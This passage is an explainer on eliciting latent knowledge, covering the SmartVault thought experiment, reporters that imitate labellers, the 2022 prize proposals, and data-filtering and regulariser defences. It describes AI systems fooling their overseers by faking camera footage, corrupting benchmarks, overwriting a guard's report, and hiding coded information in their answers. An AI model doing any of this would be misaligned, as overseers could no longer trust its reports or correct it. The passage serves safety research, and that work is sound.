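# Preventing predictive models from simulating the people who label their training data

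## How a model trained on human answers can end up imitating the answerer

Developers often train a machine-learning model on answers that people have written. A person, the labeller, answers a question about a video, photograph or document, and the training process adjusts the model until its answers match the labeller's. Developers usually want true answers, but the training signal measures only agreement with the labeller. A model can reach full agreement either by working out what is true and reporting it, or by predicting what the labeller would say. The two methods produce the same output when the labeller is right, but different outputs when the labeller is mistaken or has been deceived.

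The difference starts to matter once a model works out things that the labeller cannot see. Researchers use the term "latent knowledge" for facts that a model uses in its predictions but does not state in its output. There is fair evidence that language models have such knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on preparing models for stricter oversight than they had in training, cites work in which models could estimate whether their own answers were right, and these estimates improved with scale.

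Getting a model to state such facts is called "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK, after a December 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary security system to explain the problem, and researchers still use the terms it introduced for this example.

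### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that guards a diamond. It has a camera and many sensors and actuators that could, in the right combination, stop even a very sophisticated thief. Nobody knows how to work them all by hand, so an AI does it. The AI is built around a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and generates the video the camera would record next. People watch predicted videos and judge which ones look good. Another model learns to predict these judgments, and a search procedure looks through candidate action sequences for the one whose video should score best.

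A person can follow some of these action sequences, but many are far too complicated, and the person can judge those only by the predicted video. A thief could put a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in its place, and then take the diamond. The predicted video would look fine, and the plan that allowed the theft would get a good score.

The search ranks plans by how their videos look, so a plan that ends with a convincing film in front of the lens ranks as high as one that protects the diamond, and may rank higher. This can happen without any part of the system wanting to deceive anyone. Christiano's *My research methodology*, from earlier in 2021, describes a similar case in which a planner secretly gathers the means to hack its cameras because an invented scene can look much better than any future it could actually bring about. In a more everyday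 example from the same piece, an AI designs a computing cluster and corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's quality.

Adding cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on it. This was partly because a clever enough plan might defeat any set of sensors, and partly because they disliked the idea of people adding more and more sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system. Even a guard who checks in person is a kind of sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report.

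They wanted to question the predictor instead. To predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond after the theft, the predictor has to take the screen into account. So something in its activations, the numbers a neural network computes while processing an input, must represent the screen. If people could get an honest answer to "Does this video show what is really in the room?", they could reject every plan for which the answer was no, without needing to understand how the trick worked.

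### Two reporters that fit the same labels

The reporter is the part of the system that answers questions. In the simplest design, it is an extra output on the predictor and shares all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is going on.

Training the reporter requires questions with reliable answers, and nobody can supply those answers for plans that nobody understands. So the developers let a weak AI run the vault. Its plans are simple and its attempts at tampering are clumsy, so a labeller who sees the video and the actions can say with confidence what happened. The developers train the reporter on these easy cases and hope that it will also answer honestly in the hard ones.

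To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor makes its predictions with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variable depends on which. The predictor takes the video so far and the planned actions as given and computes probabilities for everything else, ending with the next stretch of video. The labeller has a Bayes net too, but with different variables. The labeller's might contain "where the diamond is", with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor's has a separate variable for what is at each point in space.

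A direct translator reads the predictor's variables and converts them into the labeller's. To locate the diamond, it finds the point in space that holds the diamond and checks which of the labeller's descriptions covers that point. A human simulator takes from the predictor only what the labeller would see, which is the video and the actions, and works out what the labeller would conclude from them.

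A little notation makes the trouble plain. Write *z* for the predictor's internal state and *v* for the video and actions that the labeller sees. Let *c* be the conversion from the predictor's variables to the labeller's, and let P(*s* | *v*) be the labeller's beliefs about the state of the world *s* after seeing *v*. For a question *q*, the two reporters compute:

- direct translator: Answer(*q*, *c*(*z*))
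- human simulator: Answer(*q*, P(*s* | *v*))

The labeller, who has seen only *v*, used the second formula to produce each training label. A human simulator copies this process, so it fits any set of labels made this way. The direct translator matches the labels only when *c*(*z*) and P(*s* | *v*) lead to the same answer.

| | Thief stopped in full view | Thief behind a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Where the diamond is | On its pedestal | Gone |
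| What the video shows | Diamond on its pedestal | Diamond on its pedestal |
| Labeller's answer to "Is the diamond still there?" | Yes | Yes |
| Direct translator's answer | Yes | No |
| Human simulator's answer | Yes | Yes |
| Loss, counting 1 for each mismatch with the label | 0 for both | 1 for the translator, 0 for the simulator |

The left-hand column shows the kind of case that goes into the training set. Both reporters get a loss of zero on it, so the data gives gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network to lower its loss, no basis for favouring either one. The developers try to keep cases like the right-hand one out. If one got in with the labeller's wrong answer, it would push the reporter towards simulating the labeller.

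The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes a variation on the screen example. In a series of thefts, the screen takes one second to go up, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on, until at the tenth theft it goes up between two frames of the video and leaves no trace. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same event, so a direct translator describes them almost identically, but a human simulator reports the first nine thefts and then says the diamond is safe on its pedestal at the tenth.

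### Why training might favour the simulator

Christiano raised this worry in blog posts earlier in 2021, before the SmartVault example. He imagined an AI trained both to make money for its owner and to answer questions, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 into the owner's account. Under what he called the intended policy, the model answers as honestly and as well as it can. Under the instrumental policy, it gives good answers only because they lower the loss, and it stops when they no longer do. "Instrumental policy" is a broader term than "human simulator", because a developer could replace imitation of the labeller with some other training target and a model might still learn to produce whatever scores well on that target.

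He had several reasons to expect the instrumental policy. One is that labels contain mistakes. A reporter that predicts the labeller reproduces those mistakes and so gets a lower loss than an honest one. Given enough data, training favours the policy with the lower loss, even if the difference is small.

Another reason is that a model may already have to predict people to do its main job. It could then reuse that ability to imitate the answerer, whereas answering honestly would require a whole new set of rules for turning its internal state into words. Christiano illustrated the difference with made-up figures of 1,000 bits to specify the imitating part and 10,000 bits to specify the honest one. A training process that favours simple models would tend to produce the imitating one. By December, Christiano and colleagues had moved this worry into an appendix. They pointed out that a reporter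 could also learn to simulate people from scratch, and they thought this was the harder problem because keeping the reporter from using the predictor's model of people would not prevent it.

The remaining reason is that the model's concepts may not line up with the labeller's, which makes translation expensive.

In Christiano's experience, many machine-learning researchers hope that a model will answer honestly rather than imitate the answerer. The predictor has to build an understanding of the situation anyway, so putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer a question. Christiano and colleagues themselves found this plausible at first sight. A related hope is that a model that starts out honest while it is still weak will stay honest, because each training step then needs a smaller adjustment to keep it honest than to turn it into something else.

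The hope that training will produce a truthful model is a guess about what gradient descent tends to find. The SmartVault argument doesn't show that the guess is wrong, but it does show that the labels don't support it. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a blog post for general readers, makes the same point about a questioner who never errs. Telling the truth and telling the questioner what they already believe then fit the training data equally well, so the choice between them might as well be a coin flip. Which behavior results depends on the network's built-in biases and on whatever else the developers add to training.

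### When the model's concepts differ from ours

In philosophy, an ontology is an account of what kinds of things exist. An ontology mismatch occurs when the predictor and the labeller divide the world into different kinds of things. Christiano and colleagues' most exact example is set in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive.

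The people in this invented world can't see individual cells, only how many are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. From these counts they have identified a few types of object. Type A objects have size four and stay still, while type D objects have size five and move diagonally. They call any patch that grows and shrinks without apparent reason "active". The predictor, however, has learned the rules for cells and reasons only about cells.

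To determine whether there is a D at a certain place and time, a direct translator has to contain the fact that a D is a particular pattern of five live cells. It then adds up the probability of every history of the grid in which that pattern appears at that place and time. A human simulator doesn't need this definition. It reduces the grid to block counts and then reasons about A's and D's as the people do.

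The dictionary must describe each pattern cell by cell, so its length grows in proportion to the objects' size, while the people's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly. For large enough objects, the simulator is therefore the simpler program, and a complexity penalty would favour it.

Christiano and colleagues were most concerned that a network might do part of its reasoning in ways that have no short description in anyone's terms. They saw hints of this in the language models of 2021, whose inner workings researchers could only partly recognise. They did not think an AI was likely to reason in terms of some wholly alien physics.

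### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues treat this kind of argument as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker responds with a test case, a concrete way in which the predictor and the labeller might think. The builder says what reporter the method should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that would do equally well in training. The builder may then challenge the scenario by asking for details and looking for contradictions. If the scenario turns out to be inconsistent, the breaker has to find another. If the scenario holds up, the method is rejected. In the argument above, the method was to train on easy cases, and the test case was a predictor and a labeller with different Bayes nets.

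A scenario is a counterexample if it is possible and the proposed method would still produce a human simulator in it. The model must understand the question and give a plainly wrong answer about something concrete, even though its own predictions rely on the truth. A wrong answer about whether an object that a machine assembled atom by atom is really a strawberry would not count.

One counterexample is enough to reject a method, however unlikely it is. The standard is strict because the group fears that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find a replacement. The group therefore looks for methods that would work whatever the network has learned. This approach is also faster, because people can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to build and try one.

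The breaker's failure story must be internally consistent. *My research methodology* describes one in which an AI predicts everything by simulating physics at the level of atoms. This story contradicted itself, because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of what it simulated. Christiano dropped it, then found that a repaired version, in which the AI's model of the world is merely more alien than ours, raised the same difficulty.

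Readers of such stories often object that no real network works this cleanly. Christiano agrees that real networks are messier, but he has yet to see a method that works because of the mess, and he doubts that a method that fails on simple computation would succeed on complicated computation. Others complain that ruling out one speculative danger after another limits the search to a small and contorted set of solutions. This complaint has some merit, because a counterexample shows that a method has no guarantee but is little evidence of how often a network trained in practice would go wrong.

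The group's advice for an emergency is less strict than its game. If they were given a powerful AI with hardly any time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and distrust any plan for which even one reported tampering. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a later post, describes the game as to some extent the ordinary method of philosophy, and treats it as cooperative because both players have the same goal.

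### The contest of 2022

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited the public to act as the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals that survived every counterexample published by then, even if the breaker could defeat them with a new one.

Entrants had to allow for a predictor of any size, a translation of any complexity, and tampering that no later action would ever reveal. The organisers also suspected that better data alone would not be enough. They expected a solution to need a regulariser that depended on the model's internal structure. A regulariser is a penalty added to the training loss to favour one kind of model among those that fit the data equally well.

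The organisers received 197 proposals. They awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize. Most entries explored ideas the organisers had considered before, and the organisers already had a further counterexample to each family of winning proposals.

| Idea | How it should favour the direct translator | How a human simulator could still get through |
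|---|---|---|
| Make the reporter useful to another AI | A second model must guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and good guesses earn a reward | The reporter hides information in its answers to questions that the labeller cannot settle |
| Require continuity | Answers that jump when the predictor's activations barely change incur a penalty | The predictor may store its beliefs as sentences, in which inserting "not" is a tiny change with a large effect |
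| Limit what the reporter reads | The reporter pays for each activation it depends on | It may take fewer activations to tell what the labeller will believe than to tell what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state | A compressor discards whatever would give away the labeller's view | The compressor does the simulating and passes on the labeller's conclusions |
| Intervene on the predictor | People change the predictor's state until one answer flips, then check that the other answers still make sense | The reporter watches one spot for signs of interference and acts out whatever scenario it finds encoded there |
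| Train a sequence of reporters | The predictor improves in small steps, and each reporter must stay close to the last | The predictor picks up an entirely new way of predicting, and simulation is the cheapest way to cover it |
| Let the predictor consult a model of human reasoning | Honest translation would let the predictor hand over part of its work | The predictor describes an invented world containing a computer that runs the calculation it needs |

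The top row shows how a round went. The proposal was to reward answers from which a second model can reconstruct the predictor's state, because a direct translator's answers carry real information about that state. The breaker first replied that a reporter could hide the information in its choice of words. Entrants then stripped out the wording, or allowed only short fixed answers, and required that answers agree with one another. The breaker's next reply was to use facts that the labeller cannot check. If nothing on camera bears on what is happening on the dark side of the moon, the reporter can give any answer about it and use those answers as a code.

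Nearly all of these replies assume that simulating the labeller is much simpler and quicker than translating, which is the point in dispute. Some are weaker because they need further assumptions. The Alignment Research Center conceded that the cheating compressor might need too much computation, and that compression did seem to make a bad reporter's job harder. When a reply needed an extra assumption, the organisers counted that in the entry's favour, and they gave the prizes to ideas that forced the breaker to make one.

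The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a test for the diamond that doesn't depend on a reporter's answers. Researchers would look for the reason the predicted video shows a diamond in ordinary cases without tampering. For each new plan, they would then check whether that reason still holds or the video shows a diamond for a different reason, such as a screen in front of the camera.

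## Hiding facts about people from the model

A human simulator has to predict what the labeller will notice in a video, what they will conclude, and which words they will choose. Developers could try to prevent this by training the model on data that contains as little as possible about people, hoping that a model with no means of predicting the labeller will instead report what it has worked out about the world.

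The idea predates the SmartVault. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of safe AI, called for more work on powerful systems that do not model people. They were writing about AI systems in general, but their main argument also applies to reporters.

### An inspector the system has not studied

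Their example is an AI that designs the mass transit system for a new city. Its developers are not sure it is safe, so they run it in isolation on data about invented cities, and then on stranger ones to see whether it still works well. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The developers then have to decide whether to run it on the real city and build what it proposes.

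Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the design more if the system had never learned about people. The developers can check a design only by their own judgment, which depends on how the design looks. If the system has learned about transit but not about people, it has few ways to produce a design that looks good other than producing a good one. If it has also learned what people approve of, it can optimize for approval, and may do so whenever an attractive bad design is easier to produce than a good one. They also argue that a design that looks good to the developers is more likely to actually be good if the system has learned mostly about transit than if it has learned mostly about the developers.

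Hiding facts about people from the model is meant to make an independent audit possible. If a student prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject, the mark reflects skill at passing exams, and a higher mark reveals less about the student's knowledge of the subject. Similarly, if a system's outputs share a lot of information with its inspectors' judgment, a favorable inspection reveals less about the quality of those outputs.

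The SmartVault reporter does poorly by this standard because people both provide the answers it is trained on and check its results. A good record on easy questions is therefore as consistent with a human simulator as with a direct translator. If the reporter had no information about people, the same record would be decent evidence that it was translating.

Hiding facts about people from the system does not make the audit fully independent. When inspectors reject a strange design, the developers change the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may arrive at one that happens to fool the inspectors. Kumar and Garrabrant thought this pressure was much weaker than the pressure inside training, because it acts far less often.

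They were also cautious because a bug in a system that models people could do more harm than a bug in one that models puzzles. Their toy example was a system that pursues its objective with the sign reversed, which is much worse if that objective concerns what people want. A good psychological model of people would also make it much easier for an AI to deceive them or break into their systems.

### Where the plan gets difficult

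Kumar and Garrabrant themselves noted that hiding these facts is difficult because tasks reveal information about whoever set them. For example, a transit system is for human passengers, so it is hard even to specify the task of designing one without describing them. Abstract puzzles also reveal something about their designers, especially if the designers chose them to stand in for practical problems.

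Hiding facts about people also makes a model less useful. Even if a system that knows nothing about people became superb at proving theorems or manufacturing with atomic precision, it is not obvious how anyone would use those abilities to create a better future. Objectives that people write by hand usually omit something they care about, and the usual remedy is to have the machine infer what they meant, which requires a model of them. Copying human thinking may also be the best method for some jobs.

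They concluded that developers should decide early, because a human model is worth having only if it is very good. They also said that an AI trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop a model of people than one trained on human text and video, as today's language models are.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who was at DeepMind by 2021, disagreed with most of this. In comments on the post, he pointed out that an AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, and that selecting the behaviour people want takes information, with each bit halving the remaining possibilities. He argued that the most useful systems will be those that gather the most bits about what people want and interpret them correctly, and that a system with that much information understands people well, whether or not anyone set out to teach it. He compared the Siri of the time with the AI companion in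 the film *Her*.

He thought the argument about audits was weaker than it looked. An audit checks whether a design matches people's preferences. A system that passes must already have information about those preferences, which is at least a partial human model. He also doubted that the research would matter in practice, because a developer who included human models would have a more useful product. Avoiding human models would help only if one developer got far ahead of the rest or the world agreed to hold back.

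Garrabrant replied that the post had not conveyed his real reason, which he explained in a conversation with Shah published in August 2021. He thought it very hard to tell safe reasoning about people from dangerous reasoning, because honest explanation and manipulation draw on the same understanding, but that it might be much easier to tell whether a system is thinking about transistors or about people at all. Overseers could then allow thinking about transistors and forbid thinking about people, even in a system much more capable than they are.

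Shah proposed rating human modelling on a scale from 0 to 10. He argued that a system's score depends mainly on its task and much less on who gives the feedback. An AI for physics would score low even if people trained it, and an AI for marketing would score high. Garrabrant objected that people who oversee a system usually judge how it reached its answer as well as the answer itself. Nobody knows a neat way to give feedback on reasoning without revealing a lot about the person giving it. Shah accepted this and said he had not appreciated it before. Using figures he made up on the spot, he guessed that feedback on reasoning would give a physics system ten times as much information about people, and a marketing system about 1% more.

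This concession matters for reporters because they are trained on people's answers. Even a reporter that deals only with physics learns something about people from every label.

Shah remained unpersuaded overall. He agreed that a system with no model of people would struggle to deceive them if it were only somewhat smarter than they are. A much smarter system frightened him more, because it might start seeking resources in the outside world and learn about people quickly once it encountered them. He thought training under human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as hiding facts about people. Garrabrant had no plan that he considered likely to work, and he wanted researchers to explore both approaches because their risks were different in kind.

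### When the model already has a picture of people

Christiano took up the question in June 2021, this time focusing on imitation of the labeller. He went through the ways a simulator could arise and asked which of them hiding facts about people from the model would prevent.

One way the reporter could come to simulate people is by reusing a model of them that the predictor already has. If the predictor has no information about people, there is no such model to reuse. Christiano granted that hiding this information would fully resolve this worry if developers could hide all of it.

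He doubted that they could. Anything people have made contains clues about how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. For example, people designed the SmartVault to keep other people out, and the predictor is trained on video of it.

Leaked facts can also help a human simulator predict answers, while a direct translator may have no use for them. A partial leak would therefore tilt training towards the simulator or something between the two. Christiano thought a moderate leak might do no harm, but he was not comfortable relying on that.

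### When the labels supply the picture

Hiding facts about people fails more thoroughly against a simulator that needs no ready-made model of them. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (Christiano, 2021) describes one. Instead of the conversion *c* from the predictor's concepts to the labeller's, it needs only P(*s*), the labeller's general expectations about how the world goes, and a rule O(*s*) for what each state of the world would look like on camera. To find what the labeller believes, it discards every state for which O(*s*) differs from the video *v* and rescales the probabilities of the rest. A real diamond and a film of a diamond both remain possible, but the labeller expects real diamonds far more often than films of them, so the simulator reports a diamond.

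Christiano argues that the labels already contain enough information to infer both ingredients, neither of which requires knowledge of psychology or of the labeller as a person. In one of his examples, the question is whether there is a cat in the room, and the labeller answers that there was until recently, but it has probably just left. That answer alone shows that the labeller keeps track of things out of view and expects cats to wander off. Many thousands of such answers would reveal much more. Developers cannot remove this information, because the reporter needs the same answers to learn what the labeller means by "cat" and "room".

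The form of the answers affects how much they reveal about the labeller. A reader commenting on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, another of Christiano's posts from that year, pointed out that a true answer can be worded in many ways, so a model that has to match the labeller's exact wording needs a fairly good understanding of how people think. Christiano replied that he would avoid training on exact imitation and have people judge only when one answer is clearly worse than another. Such comparisons would remove the reward for copying phrasing but would still reveal what the labeller believes, and Christiano did not think the change solved the whole problem.

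Christiano was unsure about the strength of the argument that simulation is the simpler program here. He did not think people reason in the tidy way his model assumes. He also thought the translator might be only slightly more complex than the simulator, because once training has fixed the predictor's concepts and the conversion *c*, these also largely determine the labeller's view of the world. But he could not show that this happens, and he thought it plausible that it does not.

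### Ignorance for part of training

Christiano had already devised a scheme in which the model learns facts about people only in a later stage of training. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* (2021) describes a model with two outputs, one honest and one that imitates the labeller. The first stage of training determines both outputs and part of the model's knowledge of the world, but nothing about how people answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest, including the facts about people, and keeps only versions in which the two outputs agree on a set of trusted answers.

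Christiano uses made-up figures to illustrate why this could help. Let *N* be the number of bits needed to describe the world, perhaps a trillion. Under ordinary training, imitation takes *N* + 1,000 bits and honest answers take *N* + 10,000.

In the two-stage scheme, the first stage takes *N*/2 + 11,000 bits to specify half of the world and both outputs. The second would normally take another *N*/2. But almost any picture of people that training might fill in would have them using language wrongly, and the agreement condition rules those pictures out. If only one picture in 2^10,000 survives, the condition saves 10,000 bits, and the second stage takes *N*/2 − 10,000. The total is *N* + 1,000 bits, the same as for imitation alone, because the bits needed to learn honest language are offset by the bits saved in narrowing down what people can be like.

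At best this puts the honest output and the simulator on equal terms, and Christiano needed further steps to favour the honest output. The saving also seems to shrink or vanish when the simulator works from the labeller's expectations, as in the cat example. People may have formed their view of the world by looking for simple explanations, so a program that favours simplicity would find that view easily without help from the honest output. Still, the scheme has a clear advantage over hiding because it does not depend on the finished model lacking facts about people.

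### A secret method and a secret key

Christiano's broadest objection was that hiding facts about people is "security through obscurity", cryptographers' term for systems that are safe only as long as attackers do not know how they work. Cryptographers distrust such systems because methods leak and cannot be made secret again. They prefer to publish the method and keep only a key secret, because a key is short, its owner can replace it, and a longer one can make up for attackers' faster computers.

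Facts about people are more like an encryption method than a key, because developers cannot replace them with a different set. Models also get better at inferring these facts every year, so the same degree of concealment becomes less and less effective.

Christiano did hope to make the training process too complicated for a model to predict, but by having other machine-learning systems take part in it, for example by helping people produce labels. Developers could enlarge these helpers whenever they enlarged the model, so that even a model that knew everything about the procedure might be unable to compute what its helpers would do. A developer could also let the model learn about the labeller and train it so that an adversary cannot read that information from its activations, but the developer would then need a way to tell whether the adversary has really failed.

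He thought that hiding facts about people is probably not a good way to stop imitation, and he strongly preferred methods that work even when the model understands people and its own training well. He conceded that hiding these facts would break the specific arguments in his recent posts that the problem is difficult, and he might return to the idea if everything else failed.

### Withholding biology and medicine

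Several teams have tested whether knowledge that developers leave out of training stays out of the model. They withheld biology or medicine, usually to prevent misuse, and none withheld facts about the labellers. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence of what would happen with facts about people.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary web data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. Their strong filter deleted every document that contained two or more terms from a list of suspect words, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They then tested the models on harmless questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When they scored each possible answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better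 than chance. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

The team also tried to teach the filtered models the withheld subject. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models still resisted relearning the subject after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of text about it. This is evidence for hiding facts, since it shows that a model does not quickly rebuild a whole field of knowledge from a modest amount of new text. But a model may need to know much less to simulate a labeller. It needs to know what the labeller expects, and every label is evidence of that.

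The filtered models could still use facts they had never learned. They performed well on a 1,000-question test when O'Brien and colleagues gave them passages containing the answers.

Each question in the benchmark has four options, so guessing should score about 25%, but always picking the longest option scores 46%. This rule uses no knowledge of viruses. It scores well because it fits a habit of the question-writers, which is a small-scale version of what a simulator does. The team had to drop every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone.

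In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while trying to keep knowledge of biology. They compared hiding individual tokens with deleting whole documents. They had good reason to work with single tokens, since GPT-2, an early language model by Radford and others, had picked up some basic French from sentences quoted in a few of its English training documents.

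On medical text, the largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Models trained with either filter scored near chance on questions from two sets of medical exams.

The effect of model size is less clear. Filtering handicapped larger models more, which is encouraging for hiding things from more capable models. But when Rathi and Radford trained the filtered models on medical text, the larger ones needed less of it, relative to their original training, to catch up with unfiltered ones. A simple classifier reading the filtered models' activations could also tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as in an unfiltered model, and the remaining difference shrank with size. The pair suspect that the filtered models were in effect separating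 material they had trained on from material they had not.

It is harder to say whether a filter can remove facts about people. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small subset of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. More than nine-tenths of their documents contained too few suspect terms to raise concern. But a filter for how people think would have to flag nearly all the training data, because people wrote nearly all of it.

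Current practice is much more modest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that strip sensitive personal information and sexual content from a model's pretraining data. Such filters can hide a particular person's address, but they leave in everything a model would need to predict what a typical labeller would conclude from a video.

### Working out what the data left out

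Even a perfect filter removes only explicit statements, and models can sometimes infer a fact that no single training example contains. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model draws on its training data rather than on information in the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues. They trained a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German.

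"Connecting the Dots" (2024) is closer to the problem of hidden facts. Treutlein and colleagues trained models on examples that each gave only part of the information needed to identify a concept, but the models could learn the concept and use it in quite different tasks. For example, several distances from an unnamed city to known ones can together identify it, though one distance reveals little. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained to make certain choices, such as always taking the risky option, could in some circumstances describe themselves as risk-taking.

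*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses the result closest to the case of labellers. Models were trained on claims from several sources, along with further data that supported some sources and contradicted others, and they came to absorb more from the reliable sources. According to the paper, they infer which sources to trust by combining facts scattered through the training data. A human simulator has to infer facts about the labeller in the same way, including when the labeller is likely to be wrong.

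These experiments do not rule out hiding as an approach. Their models had already trained on vast amounts of human writing, which gave them background knowledge to connect the clues. A model that had seen little about people would have less to work with. A closer test would use a model trained in one of the computer-generated worlds that Kumar and Garrabrant mentioned, and labellers who share a known blind spot. The developers would train a reporter only on questions outside the blind spot, where the labellers are right, and then ask it about cases inside. If it repeated the labellers' mistakes, it must have learned how they think from their correct answers alone.

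## Limiting what the answering part of the model can see and compute

Filtering the training data changes what the whole system learns and weakens the predictor on anything that involves people. Other designs leave the predictor unchanged and restrict only the reporter. The predictor can then contain a detailed model of the labeller, as long as honest translation remains the easiest way for the reporter to answer questions.

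Most of these designs add a regulariser to the reporter's training loss. In the pseudocode that Christiano and colleagues give, the loss is

loss = (cost of wrong answers) + λ × *R*

where *R* is the regulariser and λ sets its strength. They assume that the labels contain no mistakes, so the direct translator and the human simulator both score zero on the first term. Training then favours whichever reporter has the smaller *R*, and the builder has to find an *R* that is smaller for the translator whatever the predictor looks like.

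### Size

The reporter's size looks like a promising choice for *R*. A human simulator has to contain the labeller's concepts and the rules that connect them, such as how robbers behave and what cameras show, while a direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. Weight decay, a training technique that pulls a network's parameters towards zero, acts as a rough size penalty, and the pseudocode does something similar by adding up the squares of the reporter's parameters.

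Developers could widen the gap between the translator and the simulator by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as which places contain diamonds. The translator would then need to define only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need the labeller's whole model of the world. Even one honest reporter this narrow would be useful, because developers could train a general reporter to agree with it.

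The difficulty is that the simulator's size depends on the labeller, while the translator's size depends on the predictor. In the Game of Life example, the dictionary became larger than the people's theory of their world. Christiano and colleagues make the same point with the question of how many people are in a room. They imagine predictors that reason about rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields. With each step, the definition of "a person in the room" gets longer, while the labeller's idea of rooms and people stays the same. Eventually the translator is larger than the simulator, even for this one question. The example is unrealistic, as they admit, and the steps must stop because the physical world has finite complexity. But they thought translation might already be complicated for the neural networks of 2021.

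### Computing time

A simulator has to reason through the labeller's whole network of beliefs to answer even one question, while a translator can look up the relevant variables. A penalty on running time might therefore favour the translator.

Part of the objection to size penalties also applies here. If the predictor has ten trillion variables, almost any question may require the translator to read a great many of them, which adds up to a lot of computation even if reading each one takes little. In the Game of Life, the translator has to check every cell of a pattern, so its running time grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The simulator's running time grows more slowly because the people observe larger objects more coarsely.

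The translator has no advantage over the simulator in size, but it does in speed, because it can reuse what the predictor has already inferred about the causes of the video. The simulator has to do its own inference from the labeller's point of view. A larger predictor does more inference that the translator can reuse, so this advantage might last as models grow.

The breaker replies that the training questions may not require much inference. If they are easy, the simulator's running time stays roughly constant, and a large enough predictor again makes translation the slower method. Very hard questions do not necessarily help. Recovering a message from its encrypted form would take the simulator far too long, but the predictor could not do it either, so neither reporter could answer. Developers need questions that the predictor already answers while making its predictions, but that would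 take a simulator a great deal of computation. Christiano and colleagues had no good method for finding such questions, but could not rule out that a clever dataset would work. They were more hopeful here than in their replies to earlier proposals.

Another way to increase the computation the simulator needs is to compare its answers across many cases. Suppose some plans have a harmless-looking feature, such as repeatedly reading the same spot in memory, that corrupts the camera 49% of the time. The labeller notices the feature but thinks it leads to tampering only 1% of the time. Separately, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the thief. The diamond therefore looks safe in about half of these cases.

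Over many such cases, a direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and, independently, a safe diamond 1% of the time. The labeller considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations for a diamond that looks safe. A human simulator therefore reports each about 25% of the time, but almost never both, because one is enough to explain the video. This produces a strong negative correlation between the two reports that the predictor's own model does not contain, and a regulariser can penalise it.

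A reporter could cheat by adjusting its answers to remove such correlations, but it would first have to work out which ones the developers might check. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the computation this required would depend mostly on the labeller's model, so with a large enough predictor, cheating would still take less computation than translating. They considered this argument far from conclusive.

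Christiano and colleagues also pointed out that a speed penalty could help even if the fastest reporter is not honest. That reporter might contain a direct translator along with shortcuts that sometimes give false answers. Developers could then try to separate the translator from the shortcuts and use it alone. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve their penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to contain a translator.

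### Late-computed variables

A predictor computes its variables in some order, ending with the predicted video. A reporter that reads this video may be simulating the labeller, who would see the same video. A direct translator should be able to work from earlier variables, such as the diamond's position.

One option is to penalise the reporter for using "downstream" variables, meaning those that come late in the predictor's computation. The reporter chooses which activations to read, and the penalty is the total computation the predictor needed to produce them. In a neural network, this is similar to attaching a question-answering output to every layer and preferring the earliest one that works. The penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could avoid it by reading only the inputs and redoing the predictor's work. The pseudocode combines the two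 penalties by giving the reporter only the random numbers behind the predictor's calculation and penalising its running time, so the reporter must recompute everything that leads to a late variable in order to use it.

Suppose a thief puts up a screen, steals the diamond and leaves, and the screen rips long afterwards. A direct translator needs the predictor's calculation only up to the theft, but a human simulator also needs the rest, because the labeller's conclusion depends on whether the screen rips while the camera is running.

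### The thief who steals only if undetected

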